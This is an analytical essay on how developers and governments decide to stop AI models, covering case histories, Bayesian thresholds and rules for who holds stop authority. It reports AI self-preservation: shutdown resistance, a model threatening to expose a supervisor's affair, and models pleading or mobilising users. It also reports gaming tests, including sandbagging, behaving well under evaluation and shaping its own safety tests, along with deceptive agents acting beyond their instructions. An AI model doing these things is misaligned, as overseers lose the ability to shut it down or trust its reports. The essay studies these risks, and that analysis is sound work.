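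The dates on the test results matter most for deciding whether the government was ill informed. A careful assessment from the morning of June 12 would be strong evidence that it was well informed, while one from the following week would suggest that officials acted first and looked for reasons later. If CAISI and the NSA ultimately advised waiting longer before the restart and Lutnick overruled them, the government was by then biased toward keeping the models running, even if it had shut them down too quickly.

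Legion LegalTech's lawsuit could reveal some of this, but a judge may find little left to decide now that Lutnick has withdrawn the controls. Congress has begun asking questions, but when Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler at the July hearing whether Jassy had raised concerns before the letter went out, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. Anthropic could publish its own assessments from the days before the order, with the details of the jailbreak removed, without waiting for the court or Congress.

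## Compare other AI models that companies or governments stopped

Before the June 2026 order, no government had forced a frontier model off the market, but a few had blocked chatbots within their own borders. Companies had also withdrawn models, or decided not to release them, without being ordered to. Some of these models had millions of users when they were stopped and others had none, so the losses from stopping them differed greatly.

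### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Complaints spread quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported users' delusions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

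OpenAI acted quickly, but withdrawing the update also caused very little disruption. The previous version was ready, so customers lost only an update that was a few days old. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, so evidence of the fault arrived almost at once. Even a developer reluctant to stop a model would probably have done the same.

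The decision to release the update is more informative. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests, the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

This could have been an honest misjudgment, since the testers were vague and some worried more about the model's tone. But users' approval was a poor guide to the danger of flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer that relies on customer satisfaction will tend to underestimate harmful behaviour that its customers like, and so will err toward releasing the product.

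### What users did when GPT-4o disappeared

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. It did this to simplify the product, not because it thought GPT-4o was dangerous. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that other users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back the day after the launch, and by August 12 all paying users had it again (Willison, 2025).

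Within a day, OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o, even though it had a replacement ready that it considered better in every respect. A substitute therefore makes it much easier to stop a model only if users accept the substitute. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth and compliments, which were a milder form of the behavior OpenAI had removed in April. If a developer wanted to withdraw a model because some people had become unhealthily attached to it, those people would probably be among the loudest protesters.

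OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded, after the company gave two weeks' notice on January 29, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By then, its newer models had more adjustable personalities, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be half a million people or more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them tried to build their own versions. OpenAI did not give way this time, but it kept selling the model to software developers, so the shutdown was only partial.

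Waiting six months for users to move on works well for an outdated product. It would be far too slow for a dangerous one.

### National blocks on ChatGPT and Grok

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. A leak earlier that month had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

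In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Many of the results appeared publicly on Musk's social network, X. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. A few days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but the Philippines blocked Grok anyway. The three countries lifted their blocks over the next few weeks, with Indonesia last, at the beginning of February.

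The first restriction on Grok left the feature available to paying subscribers. One argument for this was that subscribers are easier to identify, but it also protected revenue. The company restricted the feature more broadly after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Other governments were threatening or investigating the company at the same time, though, so those two blocks may not have been the reason.

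Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked an American product. Like the foreign regulators that were first to ground the 737 MAX, they had no leading domestic company to protect, although their own citizens did lose a service. A government whose economy depends on a developer's success would probably want stronger evidence before acting against that developer.

In both sets of blocks, governments used laws they already had. Italy used privacy law, and the action against Grok concerned obscene images. Neither government had to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which is much harder to establish. Each block applied in only one country, and the model kept running elsewhere.

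### Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. It was worried enough to check the model's behaviour for 24 hours first, which it had never done before. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7 the company announced that it would not offer the model to the public, but would give it to a limited group of partners to repair software.

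By June, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The danger was real, because attackers with the same model could have looked for the same flaws. This is stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, a much weaker model. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thought the concern had been reasonable at the time.

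Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its safety policy did not require it to. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks, as the policy defines them, remained low. A developer can therefore be more cautious than its written policy suggests, as well as less cautious.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, Mythos Preview, but it kept selling its older models and nine weeks later released Fable 5, which had similar abilities and more safeguards. It also kept much of the benefit of Mythos Preview for itself, and its risk report describes the model as "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding and other work. Withholding the model from the public greatly reduced the risk that criminals would misuse it, but did much less to reduce the risk that the model would misbehave inside the company. Anthropic rated that second risk as very low but higher than for earlier models.

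### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, tests had shown high levels of deception, and the model tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. No outside body is known to have ordered OpenAI to withhold the model.

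After the flattering update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. Sixteen months later, it blocked a launch partly because of deception, at an awkward time for the company. Jackson (2026) pointed out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI's annual developer event was the next day and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

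The loss was still limited, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and so had a new model to sell. It also planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model, the version that exists before a company trains it to behave as an assistant. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay, which is fair, since most of the investment was still usable. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later.

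On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6 Astra's successor, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It created false identities to deceive programmers and put malicious code into public software projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but a member of the institute's team noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

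OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra on sale, perhaps because it judged, correctly, that GPT-6.1 was considerably worse. It might also have required stronger evidence to withdraw a model than to cancel one. Comparing the two models on the same tests would help separate these explanations, especially if OpenAI's staff had recorded how dangerous they thought each one was.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI made it generally available on July 9, after CAISI had tested it.

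Here the government wanted more caution than the company did. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety policy, and had planned a broad release. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. But OpenAI agreed to it, two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. According to The Information, Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

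OpenAI lost only 13 days of general sales of a model nobody yet relied on, and GPT-5.5 stayed available. The government also risked little by making the request, because customers lost nothing they already had.

Neither OpenAI nor the government wanted to be responsible for restricting GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request. When reporters wrote that the administration had approved the full release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was legally true under the June 2 executive order. But if GPT-5.6 had later caused a disaster, each side could have blamed the other.

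### Before release and after

The table leaves out the June order. Three of its seven cases involve models that had not reached the public.

| Case | Who acted first | Already in wide use? | How visible the harm was | How long the stop lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The regulator | Yes | Partly: the leak was public, but most data collection was not | Four weeks |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Yes, for a few days | Very: users posted examples | Permanent, with the previous version restored in about a day |
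| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI, for reasons other than safety | Yes | Harm was not the reason | Less than a week, then retired from ChatGPT six months later |
| Grok, January 2026 | xAI limited one feature, then governments blocked the service | Yes | Very: the images were public | Up to about three weeks |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | No | No public harm, but alarming test results | No general release, though a similar model came out nine weeks later |
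| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | The US government | No | No public harm | 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | No | No public harm, but poor test results | Cancelled, with a successor about seven weeks later |

Test results or concern about a model's abilities were enough to hold back all three unreleased models. In the three safety cases involving models already in use, something had gone wrong in public first. This pattern fits what the threshold formula predicts, but seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and the June order is an exception because officials acted against a model in use before anyone was known to have been hurt.

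The developer in the earlier illustration lost 10 from any stop and 110 from leaving a dangerous system running, so it withdrew a model when the chance of danger was above 9%. If it loses only 1 by holding back an unreleased model, because customers keep using the old one, its threshold falls to 0.9%. The same developer would then cancel an unreleased model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, but would keep the model running if it discovered that same 5% chance a month after launch.

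The developer is still biased before release, because the public's threshold for stopping a model falls too, from 1% to 0.1% if the public's loss from a wrongful stop also drops to 1. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up sales for safety, but they don't show whether a developer would withdraw its best-selling model.

No company in these cases did that. OpenAI came closest when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but it could restore the version its customers had been using the week before. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica had been running for only hours or days. In contrast, Italy cut off a chatbot that people had used for months, and Indonesia and Malaysia did the same with Grok. Governments therefore have the better record on withdrawals, but as with aircraft and drugs, that record includes them only when the developer has left the system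 running.

Evidence of danger is therefore much more useful before a launch than after it. If the British tests of GPT-6 Astra had been available in August, holding the model back would have been far easier than withdrawing it at the end of September. Releasing a model gradually has some of the same advantage, because fewer people depend on it while testers are still finding faults. OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Astra only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

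### Restraint that companies choose to announce

OpenAI halted training in July 2026, after its AI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It halted training again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

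In August, between these halts, OpenAI also paused some work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Counting announcements can mislead, because a developer that prevents accidents has fewer occasions to announce a pause. OpenAI would look much more willing to stop than Anthropic by that count, but it had also had more public accidents, and Jackson criticised its repeated failure to control models inside the company.

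The timing of the announcements is ambiguous too. Visible incidents may have persuaded OpenAI's leaders that the danger was greater than they had thought. The company may also have wanted reassuring news alongside the bad news. Jackson expected people to dismiss the cancellation of GPT-6.1 as publicity, but noted that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes that explanation less convincing.

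Decisions to continue are even harder to find. We know that OpenAI released the flattering update despite its testers' doubts because the company published an account after the release went wrong. If the update's harm had been less visible, OpenAI would have had no public failure to explain. Every developer may have records of many similar decisions, including some that turned out well.

### Governments without the power or the knowledge

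The European Commission does not appear to have used its AI Act powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It could not have used them against Fable 5 in June, because those powers took effect only on August 2, 2026. In January, it opened an investigation into Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Four months without a recall is very weak evidence of leniency. The Commission may have found no model that justified one, or may be negotiating with a company in private, as the law allows. A developer that withholds a bad model also removes the need for an order. We would learn more if the Commission had clear evidence against a popular model and took no action.

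Britain's AI Security Institute knew a good deal about GPT-6 Astra, but it is a research body with no legal power to take a model off the market. Its failure to stop the model is therefore not evidence of how much risk its staff would accept. According to Jackson, OpenAI apparently did not tell Australian officials for weeks that its agents had gained access to government medical data, so the officials could not have responded during that time, however strict they were.

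The US government is easier to judge, because it had shown in June that it could act, and by September it knew about several incidents. While OpenAI was pausing its training, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". In June the government had wanted to stop when the developer did not, but three months later OpenAI seemed more cautious than the government. However, Trump was speaking about the whole industry, and officials had no need to order a pause that OpenAI had already begun. It would have been a fairer test if OpenAI had refused to pause and officials had needed to decide whether to order it.

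## Allow for a system that argues for continuing

In the cases so far, people made the arguments for keeping a system running. A frontier model could also make them, even if it didn't want to survive. An executive might ask it to draft the company's reply to a regulator, or an engineer might ask it why it had failed a safety test. The model could answer either request within a minute with a fluent argument for keeping the system running.

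Whether models resist shutdown without being asked is less clear. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review, discusses an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. But the review found the wider evidence mixed. Most results for twelve of the models in another study could count as evidence against widespread resistance. When Google DeepMind researchers made the shutdown instructions clearer, three leading models stopped resisting. These experiments used models from 2025 and tested whether a model would obstruct a shutdown, not whether it could talk someone out of one.

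### How far an argument has to move the odds

Suppose a decider puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of an argument depends on how much more likely a safe system would be to make it than a dangerous one. If a safe system is ten times as likely to make it, the odds of danger fall by a factor of ten to 1 to 40, or a chance of about 2.4%.

The developer in the earlier illustration stopped a system when the probability of danger exceeded 9%, or odds of 1 to 10, so an argument for continuing would have to cut the odds by a factor of 2.5 to change its decision. The regulator that was sure to be blamed for harm stopped at 1%, or 1 to 99, so the argument would have to cut the odds by a factor of about 25. The regulator that heard complaints about every stop had a threshold of 33% and would leave the system running without any argument. An argument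 that cut the odds by a factor of five would therefore change only the developer's decision.

The strict regulator needs evidence about ten times as strong as the developer does, whether the starting probability is 20% or any other figure.

Weak arguments can add up. If each of several independent arguments is 1.4 times as likely to come from a safe system, three are enough for the developer and ten for the strict regulator. But ten arguments that rest on the same test result should count as one. A model can write ten versions of an argument as easily as one, so a decider who counts each version separately can end up below any threshold.

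A system could also argue that shutting it down would do a lot of damage. This argument leaves the chance of danger at 20% but raises the threshold for stopping, as do other losses that come with any stop. The developer's threshold reaches 20% once it believes it would lose 22 from a stop instead of 10. The public's threshold reaches 20% only if the loss from a wrongful stop is 200 instead of 10. So the developer is easier to persuade with this argument too.

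### Pleas and claims that someone can check

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) lists objections a model might use to avoid a shutdown while sounding diligent. They include the risks of switching to another system, the money already spent, the loss of institutional memory and users' dependence on the model. A safe system and a dangerous one could make any of these objections equally well, and either could just as well say that it was safe or afraid. Such a plea should therefore not change anyone's estimate of the danger, and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

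Some of these objections describe real losses. If the objection is that a hospital depends on the model, the decider can ask the hospital, and the answer may justify raising the threshold. Money already spent should not count, because it is gone whether or not the system keeps running.

A plea might even be evidence of danger. If dangerous systems were three times as likely to plead as safe ones, a plea would raise the chance of danger from 20% to 43%, and even the lenient regulator would stop the system. But models learn from human writing, which includes many pleas for life, so a safe system might plead too. A dangerous one that understood how people would react might keep quiet. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI systems, points out that studies of models resisting oversight are stylised and that no real-world base rates exist.

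A claim that someone can check is different, because the evidence comes from the tests and nobody has to trust the system. Suppose the system says it failed a safety test because the testers set up the software wrongly, so they fix the setup and run the test again. If 90% of safe systems would pass the new test and only 10% of dangerous ones would, a pass cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, to 1 to 36, or a 2.7% chance. That is low enough for the developer. The strict regulator would need the system to pass a second, independent test of the same quality, which would lower the chance of danger to about 0.3%.

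This works only if the system can't influence the result. *The Law of Stop* describes models deliberately failing tests of their abilities, and a dangerous model might also behave well whenever it recognised a safety test. If 60% of dangerous systems could pass the new test this way, a pass would reduce the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.5, to about 14%, and the developer should still stop.

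### Choosing which tests to run

Someone who reports every result honestly can still gain a lot by choosing what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate and must report the full outcome.

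With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. Each of these 60 defendants is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts them all. The judge does this despite being fully rational and knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

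The same reasoning applies to a shutdown. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are dangerous, and whoever designs the safety test wants them all to run. The designer could be the company, or a model that helps write its own evaluations. The designer's best test passes every safe system and as many dangerous ones as the decider will tolerate. The table shows the public's loss, using the earlier figures of 10 for stopping a safe system and 990 for leaving a dangerous one running.

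| Decider stops when danger is likelier than | Systems running without a test | Systems running after the designer's best test | Dangerous systems among them | Public's loss after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | About 81 | About 1 | 800 |
| 9% | 0 | 88 | 8 | 7,920 |
| 33% | 100 | 100 | 20 | 19,800 |

Stopping all 100 systems without any test would lose the public 800. This test therefore gains the public nothing if the decider uses the public's own threshold, even though the test is real and the reported results are true. If the decider uses a 9% threshold, the test makes the public almost ten times worse off, because it reassures the decider just enough to let eight dangerous systems run. A perfect test would stop only the 20 dangerous systems and lose the public nothing.

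Robertson reworked the courtroom example with a judge who especially dislikes convicting innocent people, and found that persuasion became less effective. Similarly, in the table, the designer gets fewer dangerous systems past the strictest decider.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the designer can't hide a bad outcome. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) confirms that the prosecutor benefits from being bound to report whatever the investigation finds. If a company could hide failed tests, a sensible decider would ignore the passed ones and stop every system, though real deciders may be less suspicious.

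*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) questions the other assumption, that the designer knows exactly what the decider wants. Suppose the designer thinks thresholds of 1% and 9% are equally likely. A test aimed at 9% keeps 88 systems running if the threshold is 9% and none if it is 1%, an average of 44. A test aimed at 1% keeps about 81 running in either case, so the designer would choose that more accurate test. People inside a company probably know its threshold better than they know a regulator's, which makes the company's own managers easier to manipulate in this way.

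### Checking bad news harder than good news

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge weighs all evidence correctly, but real people often test unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate think more carefully, while people who want a particular conclusion reason in whatever way is most likely to produce it. Edwards and Smith (1996) treated it as widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments against their beliefs and take agreeable ones at face value, and tried to explain how this happens.

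Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which people put saliva on a test strip to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. People who believed a change would mean they were healthy waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them retested themselves.

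An AI company could make the same mistake without anyone lying. Suppose a safety test fails 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If the chance of danger starts at 20%, a pass on the first attempt lowers it to about 5%. Now suppose engineers who can't believe a failure rerun the test up to twice and accept the first pass. If the attempts are independent, about half of dangerous systems would get through, and a pass would leave the chance of danger at about 11%. Engineers who still read the pass as a 5% risk would keep running a system that they should stop under their own 9% threshold.

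Regulators can reason this way too. An official who dreads the protests that follow a shutdown will welcome a reason not to order one. After ordering a shutdown, the same official may prefer evidence that the system was dangerous and dismiss a good argument for restarting it.

### A robot that asked people to leave it on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct experiment on pleas. In it, 85 people in Germany, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

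Thirteen of 43 people left the robot on when it objected, compared with one of 42 when it was silent. People who switched it off took 10 seconds on average if it had objected and under 5 if it had not. Some who left it on felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or worried about pressing the wrong thing.

The plea had no bearing on whether the robot was dangerous, so it can influence people when it shouldn't. But nobody in the experiment had a reason to switch the robot off, since doing so was optional and leaving it on was harmless. Even then, 30 of the 43 people who heard the plea ignored it. An official with a report of serious danger would probably find a plea much easier to ignore.

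The objection made people with a strong liking for technology hesitate longer, but it made no clear difference for people with little interest in it. This may matter more for developers than for regulators, because AI companies employ many people who strongly like technology. However, the result concerns a few seconds' hesitation among students, so it is weak evidence.

People can also react this way to a system without a face. *It was Tragic* (2025) applied the same idea to an industrial robot and found that people could interpret even its switching-off movement as a kind of death.

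### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can answer objections, which makes it much more persuasive than a robot with one scripted plea. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations about 707 political issues between 76,977 British adults and 19 models instructed to change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

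Models were most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence. They then moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When its instructions asked for facts, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong.

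*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

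The conditions in these experiments were quite different from those of a shutdown decision. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and changing their minds had no consequences for them. In the 2026 experiments, the experts did the persuading rather than being persuaded. A company's board or a regulator would normally take longer than 15 minutes, consult its staff and know that the decision mattered. The scale also measured agreement with a policy, so a shift of 12.9 points doesn't translate into a change in the chance of danger.

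The finding about the number of claims probably carries over. A decision-maker who treats 37 claims as 37 separate pieces of evidence will count one argument many times, the mistake described earlier, and some of the claims will be false. A regulator's staff could need several days to check them all, while the model can write 37 more in seconds.

### What happens to experts

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw an AI system's answers, with extracts from the sources it cited, and could change their own.

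The advice raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers replaced by wrong ones. But the citations also made bad advice more convincing. When the system gave a wrong answer to a physician who had the right one, the physician resisted in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

These physicians checked whether the sources supported the answer, but that wasn't enough because the system had chosen the sources. A safety official who receives a model's argument with links to its test logs would have the same problem. To check the claim properly, the official would need to look for evidence the model had not selected. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning that even arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out.

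The comparison isn't exact. The system was answering exam questions and hadn't been told to persuade anyone, and it gave wrong advice in only a few cases. A model arguing for its own continuation might be more misleading, but an official would have more reason to distrust it.

### Staff who use the system every day

The developer's staff have much more contact with the system than a regulator does. They use it to write code and run experiments, and they have seen it make mistakes. This familiarity could make its arguments less effective on them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, quotes a study in which an AI persuader became less persuasive to the people paired with it as the experiment went on, possibly because they grew used to its style.

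People can also come to trust a system as they get used to it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI, warns that accurate systems can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. *The Law of Stop* describes exercises in which models got past human overseers partly because the overseers had become inattentive and trusting. An engineer who has taken a model's advice on fixing code a thousand times, nearly always with good results, may also accept its explanation of a failed safety test. But that record is weak evidence that the model is honest about itself, since a dangerous model could be just as good at fixing code.

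The staff also want the system to be right. They built it, many of them own shares in the company, and it does part of their work, so they have reason to accept a good argument for continuing and to look hard for faults in a bad test result. Safety researchers are an exception, if managers listen to them.

Regulators have less contact with the system than developers do and less to gain from believing it, but they also know less about it. In the 2026 experiments, the models outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and by 5.4 among better-informed people. An official who can't judge a technical claim may have to rely on how convincing it sounds. Persuasiveness also varies between developers' models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found Anthropic's Claude the most persuasive of the models it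 tested and xAI's Grok the least, so the same official might hear a more persuasive case for one company's dangerous model than for another's.

Officials would often hear the system's case second-hand. A company could ask its model for 20 arguments and send the regulator the best three under a lawyer's name. The regulator would then have no reason to suspect that the system under investigation had written them. That matters because people resist persuasion better when they know about it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning about AI models' possible motives roughly halved the models' effect on people's views in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The topics were political, so the warning may work better or worse against a technical argument about safety.

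Users can also argue for keeping a system running. Many protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, without the model having to ask them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites reports of companion chatbots that describe themselves as hurt or afraid when a user wants to leave, and of users who feel guilty about deleting them. A model could go further and ask users to campaign for it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI models made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, and a popular model's users would mostly sympathise with keeping it. A regulator might then mistake a hundred thousand letters prompted by the model for independent evidence of what the public wants.

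On balance, the developer seems more likely to be swayed by the system's argument. Its staff hear from the system directly and often, they want to agree with it, and at a 9% threshold a modest argument is enough to persuade them. A strict regulator would be harder to persuade, even if it understood less. For a regulator with a 33% threshold, the system's argument hardly matters, because complaints from the company and its customers have already made it reluctant to shut the system down.

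### The system may be right

In the example used here, 80 of every 100 systems with a 20% chance of danger are safe. When one of those 80 says it is safe, it is telling the truth, and it may know something its testers missed, such as a fault in the test. A decider who ignored everything the system said would shut down some safe systems that a quick check could have cleared. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gained far more from the advice than they lost, although some of it was wrong.

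It is sensible to treat the system's statements as leads to check, as a detective checks an alibi before releasing a suspect. A check is worth running, no matter who suggested it, if a safe system and a dangerous one would produce different results. When nobody can check the system's claim, the decider has to act on the original 20%, and will sometimes shut down a safe system that had argued correctly for staying on.

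The system's own interests are a separate matter. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* quotes the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck, who wrote after the 2018 experiment that "the robots of today do not care". That was surely true of Nao, which was following a script, but it is less certain for current frontier models, and people who have thought carefully about it disagree.

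If a system's interests count, they raise the public's threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they count, and that being shut down would then be a loss of 10 to the system, equal to everyone else's loss from a wrongful stop. That adds an expected loss of 1 to any stop and raises the public's threshold from 1% to 1.1%. To justify running a system with a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss to the system would have to be 190. Someone who thought each of a million running copies mattered separately might accept a figure that high. Someone who thought a shutdown was more like sleep than death would put it much lower, because a company can keep a stored copy of the model and start it again later.

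The system's statements about its interests don't help much with any of this. A model that has learned from human writing can describe a fear of death whether or not it feels one. Its silence isn't good evidence either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* defines a well-behaved model as one that doesn't let its own continuity count against a shutdown. A developer that trained its models to meet that definition would also be training them not to mention any interests they had.

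Neither the developer nor the regulator can be relied on to judge the question neutrally. A developer could cite a profitable model's welfare as a reason to keep it running, or deny that the model has any so as to use it without restrictions. A regulator has less to gain from either answer, but would probably need the developer's permission to study the model closely enough to form a view.

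## Decide who may stop the system and correct for their bias

A legislator has to give someone the authority to stop an AI system, although nobody has measured how much danger the developer or the regulator would tolerate before stopping it. The law could let one of them decide alone, let either stop the system, or require both to agree. This choice affects how many dangerous systems keep running, even if it doesn't change the bias of either one.

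### One decider, either or both

Suppose the developer stops a dangerous system with probability 0.5 and a safe one with probability 0.05. The regulator is more willing to stop both kinds, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.10. Suppose also that they err independently, so the regulator is no more likely to misjudge a system the developer misjudged than any other.

If either body may stop a system on its own, a dangerous system keeps running only when both miss it. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so they catch 80% of dangerous systems. A safe system keeps running only when both leave it alone, with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so they wrongly stop 14.5% of safe systems. If both must agree to stop a system, they catch 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of dangerous systems and wrongly stop 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of safe ones.

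The table applies these rates to 1,000 systems, ten of them dangerous. As before, the public loses 10 for each safe system stopped and 990 for each dangerous one left running.

| Who may stop a system | Dangerous systems left running, out of 10 | Safe systems stopped, out of 990 | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 5 | About 50 | 5,445 |
| The regulator alone | 4 | 99 | 4,950 |
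| Either | 2 | About 144 | 3,416 |
| Only both together | 7 | About 5 | 6,980 |

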